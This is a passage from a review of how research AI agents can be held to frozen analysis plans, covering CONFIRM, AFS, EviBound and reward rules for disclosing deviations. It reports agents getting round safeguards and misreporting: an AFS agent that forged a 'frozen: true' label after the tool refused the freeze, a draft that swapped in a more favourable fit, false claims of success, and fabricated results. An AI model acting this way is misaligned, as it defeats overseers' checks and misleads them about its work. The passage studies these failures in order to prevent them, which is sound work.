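| Both checkers | 405 | 95 | 81% |

Litvak's results show the benefit of the "either" rule: pooling the output of all the systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. But Litvak didn't measure false positives, and pooling must have kept every system's false alarms too. The "both" rule depends heavily on the checkers' errors being independent. RegCheck can repeat its judgement several times and take the most common verdict, which reduces random variation, but a model that misreads a plan for a systematic reason will usually misread it again. Using two models from different companies is better, though they may still share some errors.

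It makes sense to run the hash and settings checks first. They can flag a trivial difference, but they almost never flag one that isn't there. The language model then judges only the parts of the plan that can't be checked by exact comparison, and a person can review its flags before anyone loses credit. Each flag should include the line of the plan and the log entry that conflict, because a specific claim is much quicker to confirm or dismiss. In the astrophysics project's comparison of models, 295 of 308 rejections included the specific defect.

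The operator also needs error rates for its checker. It can take runs known to be faithful, change one thing in each, such as a seed or an exclusion rule, and count how many changes the checker finds. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a similar test for AI auditors, which have to find deliberately corrupted claims among an agent's results. The auditors work in a fresh, read-only environment without network access or memory of earlier runs, so they can't look up the answers.

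Once s and f are known, the operator can estimate how common deviations are from q, the share of all runs that the checker flags:

b = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a checker flags 90% of the runs that deviate from the plan and 10% of those that don't. If it flags 14% of all runs, then 5% deviate. When deviations are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change this estimate a lot. If the rate is actually 12% instead of 10%, only 2.6% of runs deviate. The operator can catch such an error by checking a random sample of runs by hand, including some that the checker passed.

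## How well do systems that freeze the plan work?

Several groups have built systems that combine a frozen plan with software that controls what an agent may run or report. CONFIRM, a system for agents that analyse brain scans, has the most extensive test results.

### How CONFIRM works

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, divide the work so that a language model writes the plan, ordinary code carries it out, and fixed rules decide whether the agent may report the claim. Take the claim that people with Alzheimer's dementia have a smaller hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. CONFIRM handles it in five steps:

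1. The language model turns the claim into a structured plan. The plan names the outcome (hippocampal volume), the two groups, the expected direction, the covariates (variables that the analysis adjusts for, such as age and scanning site), one dataset for discovery and another for replication, the number of tests, and the thresholds for passing.
2. The software checks that no required field is missing, then hashes and locks the plan. Only after that does it read any outcome data.
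3. Fixed scripts fit the planned model, repeat it with alternative analysis choices, and fit it again on the replication data.
4. Five gates check the plan and the results.
5. The language model writes a summary, and the software discards any number that differs from the recorded results.

| Gate | A claim passes if |
|---|---|
| Search history | The agent's search is documented, and the result is significant after correction for every test |
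| Confounds | The analysis adjusts for site, scanner, field strength and software version wherever these are associated with the predictor |
| Power | The study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect, by default 0.3 standard deviations |
| Stability | At least 60% of the alternative analyses agree |
| Replication | The effect has the same direction and p < 0.05 in every replication dataset |

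For the first gate, the software needs to know how many tests the agent ran. It doesn't rely on the plan alone:

M_eff = max(M_declared, M_logged, M_observed)

These are the number of tests in the plan, the number in the agent's history, and the number of outcomes or brain regions that the code fitted. Suppose an agent in the probe study has one test in its plan and 12 in its log, and its script fits probes on 32 layers. Under this rule, M_eff is 32 and the p-value has to be at most 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. Taking the largest count can still be too lenient, because if the 12 logged tests were different from the 32 fitted ones, the agent ran 44. CONFIRM withholds a claim whose search history is unknown, but it can't count a test that the agent ran somewhere else.

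The user chooses one of three standards before seeing any results. Screen requires the first two gates, Replicate adds the replication gate, and Full requires all five.

When a claim fails, its verdict stands, but the language model can propose follow-up analyses within a fixed budget. It is told which gates failed and what it must not change. A validator rejects any proposal that changes the predictor, the expected direction, the datasets or the thresholds, or that drops a covariate. Every hypothesis tried adds to the count of tests, and the software rechecks provisional passes against the final count. A revision that passes counts as exploratory until the software tests it on held-out data.

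In one example, CONFIRM withheld the claim that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, because the plan didn't adjust for the version of the image-processing software. Four versions had produced the measurements, and the version was associated with age. The language model proposed three revisions, all of which adjusted for the software version. The validator rejected one because it also restricted the sample to people aged 65 or older, a subgroup that wasn't on the permitted list. The other two passed every gate and held up on the holdout data.

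### The benchmark and its flawed controls

Wei and colleagues built NeuroClaimBench, a set of 489 claims with fixed plans and data, to test CONFIRM. It includes 150 controls with a deliberate flaw, which no system should report. In 42, the two groups come mostly from different scanning sites, so a difference between scanners can look like a difference between patients. Another 42 rest on a significant result picked from many tests without correction, and 42 use shuffled diagnoses. The remaining controls have too few participants (21) or failed to replicate (3).

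The main results also use 70 claims with a reference answer from the published literature, which supports 51 of them and doesn't support the other 19. Language models assessed the literature and experts settled the labels. The researchers found too little direct evidence to assign an answer to 221 of the 489 claims, so those claims don't count towards the scores.

The researchers compared CONFIRM with four other ways of deciding what to report. They adapted a fixed rule from VERITAS and a panel of three language-model reviewers from NeuroClaw, both existing neuroimaging systems. The other two were a single language model acting as judge and a filter that accepts any effect with the expected direction and p < 0.05 in every dataset. The table covers the 46 literature claims that every method could handle and all 150 controls. The last column leaves out the 42 controls with a site confound and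 is calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Supported claims accepted (of 31) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 15) | Controls accepted (of 150) | Controls accepted without site confounds (of 108) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS rule | 65% | 40% | 38% | 14% |
| NeuroClaw panel | 48% | 13% | 23% | 1% |
| Single judge | 55% | 20% | 29% | 2% |
| Significance filter | 52% | 13% | 28% | 1% |
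| CONFIRM-Screen | 61% | 40% | 3% | 5% |
| CONFIRM-Replicate | 48% | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| CONFIRM-Full | 48% | 13% | 0% | 0% |

CONFIRM accepted at most 3% of the controls, while the other methods accepted 23–38%. But nearly all of that gap comes from the site-confounded controls, of which the other methods accepted 79–100%. On the remaining 108 controls, three of the four other methods did slightly better than CONFIRM-Screen.

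The researchers built these 42 controls by drawing the groups from different sites and leaving the site out of the analysis. The confound gate checks for exactly this combination and, as expected, caught all 42. When Wei and colleagues removed this gate from CONFIRM-Full, the share of accepted controls rose by 24 percentage points, to about the level of the NeuroClaw panel. Removing the replication gate added 2 points and removing the power gate added 1. Removing any other gate made no difference, but those gates may still be useful, because if two gates catch the same flawed claim, removing only one of them changes nothing.

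The percentages also depend on how many controls of each kind the researchers included. Site-confounded claims make up 28% of the controls, but a real agent might produce a much smaller or larger share. Among the 30 supported claims that CONFIRM-Full withheld from the full literature set, only about one failed the confound gate.

It is still worrying that the language-model judges accepted most of the confounded claims even though they had the figures showing that site was associated with the groups. A simple statistical test written into the software is better than a judge at catching a problem that the operator can specify in advance.

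### Does freezing the plan explain the gain?

The benchmark can't show how well freezing the plan works, because every method in the comparison judged the same frozen claims. The follow-up experiments can't show it either, since all their versions used the same validator and the same correction for repeated tests. The paper's appendices describe tests without individual gates and with different thresholds, but none in which the agent could edit its plan after seeing the results.

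Such a test would be fairly simple. The researchers could shuffle the labels in a set of datasets so that any effect an agent reports is false. They could then freeze the plans of half the agents, let the other half revise theirs after seeing results, and apply the same gates to both groups. The difference in false claims between the groups would be the effect of freezing.

For now, CONFIRM's results support fixed reporting rules more than they support preregistration. The two are related, because a rule isn't fixed if the agent can loosen it afterwards. But an operator could apply the confound gate to an analysis that nobody had preregistered.

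### How does CONFIRM do on real claims?

On literature claims, CONFIRM-Full did no better than simpler methods. In the table above, it accepted the same shares of supported and unsupported claims as the NeuroClaw panel. The significance filter accepted slightly more supported claims and the same share of unsupported ones. On the full set of 70 claims, CONFIRM-Full and the single judge each recovered 41% of the supported claims. CONFIRM-Full accepted 11% of the unsupported claims and the judge accepted 21%, a difference of only two claims out of 19.

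CONFIRM-Full therefore withheld 59% of the claims that the literature supports. Of the withheld claims, 87% failed the replication gate, and Wei and colleagues conclude that the effects don't hold in these datasets under a fixed analysis. That may be right for many of them, but requiring replication also rejects some true effects by chance. If a discovery study and a replication each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

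Results on the holdout are more encouraging. CONFIRM wrote and ran 289 plans of its own and confirmed 74. The researchers later tested 65 of the confirmed claims and 144 of the withheld ones on data not used for the verdicts. On that data, 63% of the confirmed claims and 15% of the withheld ones passed the replication gate, so the verdicts did predict results on new data. Only 25% of the confirmed claims passed all five gates again, but 22 of the failures were on power alone. Wei and colleagues don't report how well the significance filter would have predicted the same outcomes, so it's unclear whether the extra gates helped.

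The follow-up search illustrates why revised analyses need new data. GPT-5.5 revised the 215 withheld claims and produced 70 revisions that passed every gate when it had CONFIRM's diagnosis, 49 when it learned only that the claim had failed, and 54 when it criticised its own work. Most of these revisions then failed on new holdout data. Only 17% of those made with the diagnosis held up, compared with 7% and 9% for the other two conditions. In a separate search, none of 10,716 revisions of the flawed controls passed.

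Wei and colleagues also used CONFIRM to audit the NeuroClaw panel's decisions. When they reported a claim only if both systems accepted it, the share of accepted controls fell from 23% to 0%, and the panel lost none of the supported claims it had accepted. Again, almost all the rejected controls had a site confound. An operator that already has an agent can add this step with little effort, but the audit requires a plan dated before the results.

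### AFS and rules that an agent can't break

*Research-Native by Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AFS (Agent for Science), a platform that the developer IdeaHorizon built for research projects that can last for days and include many experiments. In AFS, an analysis agent writes and freezes the preregistration, and a separate experiment agent carries it out. The software will not start an experiment without a frozen preregistration. It also compares the run's settings with the frozen ones, key by key, before anything runs. In the probe study, this check would expose a change from 10 seeds to 14 before the agent trained any probes.

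An agent can amend a frozen plan only if it gives a reason. The software keeps the old version and detects the changes itself rather than relying on the agent's description. Until the amendment is frozen too, a new run can start only if it explicitly names the older version. The experiment agent can report whether its data are sound, but the analysis agent decides what they mean for the hypothesis.

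The design follows from an argument about where to put a rule. Wang and colleagues compare three places:

| Where the rule is | Example | What the developers observed |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | "You must freeze the preregistration before running" | Under pressure, agents repeat the rule and then work around it |
| In a check after the run | The software looks for a freeze once the run is over | The check finds the problem too late to prevent it |
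| In what the software can represent | An experiment can't start without a frozen preregistration | The agent can't create the forbidden state |

In programming, an "unrepresentable state" is one that a program has no way to record or enter. The developers learned how hard it is to make a state unrepresentable when an agent forged a freeze. The software had blocked the freeze because the paper's reviewers wanted revisions. The agent saved the paper again with the label `frozen: true` and noted in the record that the proper tool had rejected its request. AFS now rejects attempts to save that label and deletes it from anything an agent submits. The forgery was possible because the developers hadn't thought of that route, and there may be others.

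An earlier version of AFS also checked the quality of an agent's work after a run, and stopped the agent if the work failed. In 324 transcripts, the developers found 87 series of failed checks, and the agent later fixed the problem in only 11. They removed the automatic stop and now pass the findings to a reviewer. The figures come from their own logs, with no comparison group, so they can't show that the new arrangement works better.

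A strict gate can also produce nonsense. One early gate required a numeric threshold for evidence against each hypothesis. For a historical question with nothing to measure, the model made up a rule that a gap of 30 years would weaken the hypothesis and a gap of 20 years would refute it. The plan passed the gate even though these numbers were meaningless. AFS now accepts a plain statement as a condition for success and calls for the source of any number. An agent could invent a source too, so someone still has to read it.

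The default effect size in CONFIRM's power gate is also somewhat arbitrary, but using the same one for every claim stops an agent from choosing a convenient value. When Wei and colleagues tried other values, the results barely changed between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, but recovery fell from 41% to 14% at 0.1. Operators can test their own thresholds the same way.

#### A deviation that the gates missed

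Wang and colleagues describe one project in which the frozen plan changed the conclusion. An AFS agent simulated the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, to estimate the temperature at which the magnet loses its magnetism. Physicists know that the exact answer for the two-dimensional version is 2.269185 in the model's units. The preregistered plan was to fit the data with a specific weighted method, and the prediction was that the estimate would fall within two standard errors of the exact value.

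The weighted fit gave 2.268776, which is 2.8 standard errors from the predicted value, so the prediction failed. But the first complete draft reported success. It described the weighted method but gave the number from an unweighted fit, which was only 1.17 standard errors away. Four rounds of automated review missed the switch before a person noticed it, and the agent then corrected the verdict.

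The preregistration settled which number counted, but none of the software's gates caught the wrong one, because checking the settings before a run can't show which result the agent will later report in its paper. If the plan had given only the threshold and not the fitting method, the agent could have defended either verdict. A program that recalculates the claim from the frozen rule would have caught the error.

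AFS also takes a lot of time. In one 131-minute round on a smaller version of the same question, filing evidence, reviewing and coordinating took nearly half the time. The developers call this overhead heavy for simple problems.

The AFS paper acknowledges that the system has no benchmark and hasn't been run with its gates disabled or compared with an ordinary coding agent. Four of the five measures in an early test suite couldn't distinguish any two configurations. The paper therefore describes ideas and failures in detail, but it doesn't estimate how often the design prevents a false claim.

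### EviBound

Agents sometimes report finishing a task when no output exists. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system with two gates meant to prevent this. Before a run, three AI agents must approve a contract that lists the evidence the run will produce, such as a run number, output files and metrics with permitted ranges. After the run, the software looks for this evidence in MLflow, a program that records machine-learning experiments.

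Chen tested three versions on eight short tasks, running each once with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With instructions alone, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks without leaving the required evidence. With only the second gate, Chen counted two false claims. With both gates, the agent made no false claims, and the first gate blocked one task because its contract contained placeholders.

The drop from two to none is less meaningful than it looks. Chen says the second gate rejected both claims after the run, so they wouldn't have reached the report. The first gate prevented two wasted runs, which is useful but different from keeping claims out of the report. Chen also argues that one run per task is enough because a record either exists or doesn't. That makes each check certain, but an agent may save its files in one run and forget to in the next.

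EviBound doesn't hold an agent to a research plan. In the probe study, it could confirm that a file containing an AUROC existed, but not that the agent had used the planned seeds or test. If a metric falls outside its permitted range, the software sends the task back for "contract refinement". That may be sensible for an engineering task, but it lets the agent change the criterion for success after seeing the result.

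### Fixing the test and hiding the data

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a system that doesn't let the agent choose the statistical test. The software generates a fixed program with a gap for the agent's code. The agent can improve a classifier there, but the fixed program loads the validation data, runs the test and calculates the p-value. A second layer counts every test against an error budget.

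In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, ordinary testing at the 0.05 level found 64% of the true effects (about 128), but 41% of its discoveries were false (about 90). With the error budget, the system found 29% of the true effects (about 58), and only 1.1% of its discoveries were false, which is fewer than one on average. A sponsor might reasonably decide that this misses too many true effects for exploratory work.

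The simulation assumed valid p-values, and a case study shows how much the results depend on that assumption. The case study tested five proposed improvements to a wine classifier. An invalid test that treated overlapping data as independent produced three discoveries even under the strict budget, while a valid test on separate data produced none.

Sargsyan also tested generated code with and without isolation from the validation data. Sargsyan instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write code that maximised validation accuracy and loaded any validation data it could find, and gave it the file's exact location. All of the working programs read the file when they weren't isolated, and none did in a sandbox where the file didn't exist. With ordinary instructions, the model's code never tried to read the file, even though the model had been given its location. This is good evidence that isolation works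 against direct attempts to read validation data, but Sargsyan hadn't connected the sandbox to the main system.

### The systems compared

Most of the published examples from the Brain Researcher platform did not use its full procedure. In that procedure, described in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), the platform seals a commitment card before the run, and its own engine then executes the protocol. The paper demonstrates this on one public example about working memory. In the other cases an agent carried out the analysis, and in one of them the platform only reviewed completed work. The paper states how strong the preregistration was in each case, which would be a good practice for other developers to adopt.

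| System | What is frozen | Who enforces it | What the developers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONFIRM | Claim, datasets, covariates, declared number of tests and thresholds | Code that locks the plan before reading outcomes, and five fixed gates | 0–3% of 150 flawed controls accepted, compared with 23–38% for other methods |
| AFS | Questions, conditions for success and run settings | Software that refuses to start runs or save forbidden records | Operating costs and two worked projects, with no benchmark |
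| EviBound | The evidence that a run must leave, though the agent can revise it after a failure | Three AI agents before the run, a database check after it | False claims of success on 8 tasks: 8 with no gates, 2 with one, 0 with both |
| Sargsyan's system | Statistical test, division of the data and error budget | A generated program, with a separate sandbox | 1.1% false discoveries in simulation, compared with 41%; no reads of hidden data in the sandbox |
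| Brain Researcher | A commitment card, in the full procedure | The platform's engine, in the full procedure | One public demonstration of the full procedure |

Readers can't use the percentages in the last column to rank the systems, because they measure different things. CONFIRM's figure depends on which flaws the researchers planted, Sargsyan's on the share of true hypotheses in a simulation, and EviBound's on whether files exist. Each system's developers also designed its tests. To compare two systems, an operator would have to give both the same agent and the same research questions, including some about effects known to be absent, and count the false claims in the final reports.

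## How should changes of plan be judged and rewarded?

Once a study is under way, the planned analysis sometimes turns out to be worse than an alternative. Vaccaro concedes that strict adherence can force researchers to report analyses they later recognise as poor, but thinks this drawback is worth accepting. Vaccaro also accepts deviations that researchers clearly disclose and justify. These justifications are hard to judge, because an agent that has seen a disappointing result can usually find a respectable reason to change the analysis.

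### When the plan is wrong

In the probe study, the script might have a bug, or the company that hosts the text classifier might withdraw it halfway through. Following the plan would then be pointless or impossible.

A failed assumption is harder to notice. Suppose the planned test treats the 2,000 questions as independent, but they come in groups of 20 from the same encyclopedia article, and chance errors within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The true standard error is then larger than the test assumes by a factor of

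√(1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 1.7

and a one-sided test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 17% of the time. An agent that keeps to this plan runs a worse test than one that switches to a method that allows for the groups.

### Does the change weaken the test?

In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), the psychologist Daniël Lakens proposes judging a deviation by how it affects the severity of the test. A severe test is likely to count against false claims and support true ones. Lakens argues that deviations can lower or raise severity, and can also make the inference more valid, meaning that the analysis better answers the intended question. Switching to the method that allows for groups raises severity because it lowers the false-positive rate from 17% back to 5%.

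Lakens discusses five situations in which researchers may need to deviate. In the probe study, they could look like this:

| Situation | Example | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | The provider withdraws the text classifier | Less severe if the agent picks a weak replacement |
| Error in the plan | The plan names layer 20 of a model that has only 16 | Little, if the agent corrects it before seeing scores |
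| Missing information | The plan has no rule for answers cut off at the length limit | Less severe if the agent picks the rule that helps its claim |
| Violated assumption | Questions from one article are not independent | More severe with a suitable test |
| False auxiliary hypothesis | The labels turn out to be less accurate than the agent assumed | More valid with corrected labels, but less severe if the agent rechecks only the probe's mistakes |

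An auxiliary hypothesis is an assumption that has to be true for the test to work but isn't what the study is about, such as the assumption that the labels are accurate.

*Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a post on a philosophy of statistics blog, agrees with Lakens that preregistration should rest on a philosophy of science, in this case one centred on severe tests. But critics can also use severity to argue against flexible plans, because nobody knows the error rate of the whole procedure if researchers can change the analysis in response to the data. Lakens describes the same trade-off in a 2025 talk, *The Benefits of Preregistration and Registered Reports*, where he says that researchers who deviate from their plan give up guaranteed error control for a subjective judgement that the new analysis is more valid.

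How serious a change of plan is depends on what the agent knew at the time. If it had seen nothing related to the outcome, a valid new test keeps its 5% error rate. If it had seen the scores, the error rate depends on what it would have done had the scores been different, which nobody can observe.

### How to amend a frozen plan

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Before running anything under the new plan, the agent files an amendment in the register with the date, the reason, and the old and new wording.
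2. It states which results it has seen. The sandbox attaches its own record of the files the agent opened and the scores it received.
3. A reviewer who hasn't seen the results decides whether the reason is sound and whether the change makes the test more or less severe.
4. The agent runs both the planned analysis and the new one, if the planned one can still run, and reports both.
5. If the agent filed the amendment before seeing any relevant result, the new analysis can decide the claim. Otherwise the new analysis is exploratory, and only the planned analysis can count as confirmatory.

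The second step deals with the difficulty human researchers have in proving when they changed their plans. *Multi-Stage Registration*, a blog post, describes a fictional researcher, Reggie, who collects extra participants and removes some data before the analysis, then honestly reports both changes. Readers have only his word for when he made them, so he can no longer call his test confirmatory. The post recommends registering a study in stages, which records when, why and how the plan changed. A sandbox can keep this record automatically.

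The third step comes from registered reports, where, according to Lakens's talk, the editor may consult the reviewers before approving or rejecting a change. A standard format for reporting changes makes the reviewer's job easier, and *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) offers one for human researchers.

Reporting both the planned and the changed analysis limits the harm from a change made after seeing the results. If the planned analysis is valid and the claim needs support from both, the false-positive rate is still at most 5%. If support from either one is enough, the rate can reach 10% when both analyses were fixed in advance, and more if the agent chose the second after looking at the scores.

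#### A justified change and an unjustified one

Suppose the script saves the model's activations before it scores anything, and a routine check finds thousands of identical rows. The script has been reading the blank padding after short answers instead of the answers. Before the scoring service has returned any results, the agent files an amendment that corrects one line, and the reviewer approves it. The corrected script gives a gain of 0.024 with a p-value of 0.02, while the original gives the probe an AUROC close to 0.5, as expected from a detector that reads padding. The corrected result is confirmatory, and the claim counts as supported.

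The earlier agent wants to drop three "unstable" seeds, which would raise its mean gain from 0.0175 to 0.025. It files a dated amendment that gives a reason, but according to the log it had already received all the scores. The change also makes the test less severe. Given the variation between seeds assumed earlier, dropping the worst three of ten raises the mean gain by about 0.007 on average, even if nothing is wrong with them. The claim is therefore judged by the planned analysis, and it fails. The agent can report the 0.025 as exploratory and propose a new study with new questions. It could have avoided the dispute by including a rule in the original plan, such as excluding, for either detector, any seed whose training loss fails to fall.

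### An amendment ledger in use

Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, used a similar procedure in a project on how Chinese provincial guidelines for science funding changed over the years. Language models did much of the work. Before the confirmatory phase, the researchers froze a protocol for measuring how well the project kept its records. The protocol sorts amendments into three tiers:

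| Tier | Rule |
|---|---|
| Typographic fix | Applies everywhere |
| Clarification | Applies everywhere, but the record must argue that no computed result changes |
| Substantive change | Applies only to future events, and not at all once the observation period closes |

Every amendment includes a "blindness declaration" that records whether the person proposing it had already seen the relevant results. If they had, the researchers have to report results under both the old rule and the new one. A separate ledger lists deviations, and eight kinds of event, including failed checks and manual overrides, require an entry.

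The project logged 53 amendments that a person had ruled on. Zhou and Yu warn that a logged decision doesn't show how much thought went into it. In one case, two frozen rules conflicted. A scan was meant to keep results out of the files sent to the models, but it rejected a package whose only purpose was to deliver machine-generated evidence. The researchers amended the rule, reran all their software tests, obtained an outside review and froze everything again. They followed the same steps when this kind of conflict came up later.

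The ledger also kept an unflattering figure from being replaced. An audit found enough evidence for only 10 of 30 sampled claims. The researchers prepared a second round of human review, but withdrew the review cards after finding unfilled placeholders in them. They then amended the procedure for future reviews and left the original figure in the paper.

The most demanding test came at the end, when a program applied the plan's rule for abandoning the main claim to data the operators had not read. The result was "No-Go", so the researchers stopped the project and withdrew the claim. They had a sealed contingency plan for a test that couldn't be evaluated, but they didn't extend it to a test that had failed.

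This is one project, and the same team ran it, wrote the rules and measured compliance. Zhou and Yu had no comparison group and do not claim that the procedure improved the research. They show that a small team can keep such a ledger, and that the team obeyed the rule even when doing so meant giving up its main result.

### What happens when null results count

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

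Part of this gap could come from the choice of hypotheses. Researchers may prefer a registered report when they doubt an effect, since they know the journal will publish a null result. Many early registered reports were also replications of disputed findings. The study's preprint reports that the share of positive results in registered reports rose only to 50% when direct replications were left out. Leaving them out removes one kind of selection, but researchers also chose which other ideas to submit as registered reports.

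The choice of hypotheses can't easily explain the 96%, however. If a share π of the tested hypotheses is true, honest reporting gives

share of positive results = π × power + (1 − π) × α

With 80% power and α = 0.05, at most 80% of results would be positive, even if every hypothesis were true. The 44% positive rate in registered reports would fit a field in which about half of the hypotheses are true.

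Lakens's talk mentions a similar change in medicine. Before 2000, 17 of 30 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 after registration was introduced. Other changes in the same period may have contributed to the drop. The evidence is mixed on whether preregistration without a promise to publish increases the share of null results, which suggests that the promise itself accounts for some of the effect. A sponsor can make the same promise to an agent by fixing the reward before the results exist.

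### What could still tempt the agent?

An agent that earns as much for a null result as for a positive one may still want to save effort, and a study that could never have found anything is an easy way to earn the reward. With 200 test questions instead of 2,000, the probe study would miss a true gain of 0.03 about three times in four. The sponsor should therefore require a minimum power and an outcome-neutral check before accepting a plan. Inventing results takes even less effort. *Research-Native by Construction* cites an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which agents fabricated or invalidated experimental results in 80% of runs.

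An agent can also register something that everyone already knows, such as "the probe does better than guessing". One defence is to ask independent forecasters for the probability p that the claim will succeed, and to measure how much the study could teach them:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a yes-or-no forecast is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.29 bits at 0.95 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. The forecasts can't come from the agent, because it would have a reason to feign uncertainty. A coin toss also gets the maximum score, so a reviewer has to judge before the study whether the question matters. Under the *Registered Reports Guidelines*, the importance or novelty of the results doesn't affect the journal's decision.

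Vague plans are the hardest to prevent. Required fields help, but an agent can fill them with meaningless numbers, as one did in AFS. It works better to give the plan to two other agents, have each write the analysis program separately, and run both programs on made-up data. If the programs produce different verdicts, the plan is too vague to register.

### Three reward rules

A sponsor can penalise every deviation, penalise only undisclosed ones, or void the whole reward if a check finds an undisclosed deviation. Suppose a completed study earns 10 points whatever its result, and an agent has changed its plan for a good reason. Filing the amendment and running both analyses takes effort worth 1 point. If the agent conceals the change, the checker catches it with probability d. The table gives the agent's expected payoff.

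| Rule | Discloses | Conceals | Conceals, d = 0.2 | Conceals, d = 0.5 | Disclosure is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduct 4 points for every known deviation | 5 | 10 − 4d | 9.2 | 8 | Never |
| Deduct 4 points for an undisclosed deviation | 9 | 10 − 4d | 9.2 | 8 | d > 0.25 |
| Void the reward for an undisclosed deviation | 9 | 10 − 10d | 8 | 5 | d > 0.1 |

Penalising every deviation is the worst of the three. It always penalises an agent that discloses a deviation, but penalises one that conceals a deviation only if the checker catches it. The rule also encourages agents to write vague plans and to carry on with a script they know is broken. Voiding the reward has the same flaw if the check compares the run with the original plan and ignores amendments.

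Under the other two rules, honesty pays if detection is good enough. Voiding the reward works with a weaker checker, but false alarms become more expensive. If the checker wrongly flags an honest report with probability f, disclosure is better when

(d − f) × penalty > cost of disclosure

With d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, both rules still favour honesty. But voiding would take the entire reward from one honest agent in ten, so a person should confirm the flag first. The smaller deduction is safer when nobody has time to check.

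The table leaves out agents that change the plan without a good reason. Suppose skipping three seeds saves effort worth 2 points. If disclosed changes cost nothing, the agent earns 10 + 2 − 1 = 11 points by skipping the seeds and admitting it, more than the 10 it would earn by following the plan. The sponsor therefore needs a deduction r for disclosed changes that the reviewer rejects. It has to be large enough to make the shortcut unprofitable and small enough that the agent still prefers to confess:

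1 < r < d × penalty − 1

If concealment voids the reward and d = 0.5, r can be anywhere between 1 and 4 points. If the penalty for concealment is only 4 points and the checker is the same, no value of r works. An agent that runs the planned analysis in full and adds an exploratory one should lose no points, since readers still get the result they were promised.

In these figures d is a single number, but a checker may catch nearly all extra seeds and almost no secret rehearsals. Training would push the agent towards whichever deviation the checker misses. The sponsor should set the penalty using the detection rate for the hardest-to-detect deviation it can think of, and audit some studies with a method that isn't used in training.

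### Do any training methods reward plan fidelity?

Several groups have trained agents to follow plans, though none of the plans were preregistrations. *PilotRL* (2025) has a language model score each action from 0 to 2 for compliance with an overall plan, and adds this score to the rewards for correct format and task success. *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that operate phone apps. These agents sometimes state the right next step and then do something else, and ordinary training penalises the correct plan along with the wrong action. PACT exempts the correct plan from the penalty. It raised consistency between plan and action from 83.7% to 89.7% on one benchmark, and task success from 60.3% to 69.0% on another.

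*Plan Before Search* (2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching for documents. It uses the reward

R = R_answer + R_aux if R_answer = 0, and R = R_answer otherwise

where R_aux includes a score for how closely the wording of the agent's reasoning matches its plan. Agents therefore earn credit for the plan only when they get no credit for the answer. This is a reasonable way to help a beginner learn to search, but it measures matching words, and an agent could discuss all ten planned seeds in its reasoning and run seven.

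Scoring rules from other tasks also need to change before they are used to reward research. Oota and colleagues sensibly told their adherence judge to assess adherence separately from the plan's quality and from success. But their instructions, like the matching program, allow extra actions, and in a hypothesis test, running four extra seeds can by itself be a serious deviation from the plan. Jia and colleagues have their judge assess the original plan and any later plan separately, which is closer to what judging an amendment requires.

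Liu and colleagues would use compliance as a signal during a run, for example to trigger a reminder, rather than maximise it. That advice fits research too, since an agent trained to maximise compliance would be rewarded for following a faulty plan.

No published study appears to have trained research agents to disclose departures from a frozen plan. A sponsor could run one by training two copies of an agent, penalizing one for every deviation and the other only for undisclosed deviations. The sponsor would then give both copies new studies with planted bugs and disappointing early scores. If the payoff table is a good guide, the second copy should file more amendments, and a full audit should find fewer undisclosed changes in its work.
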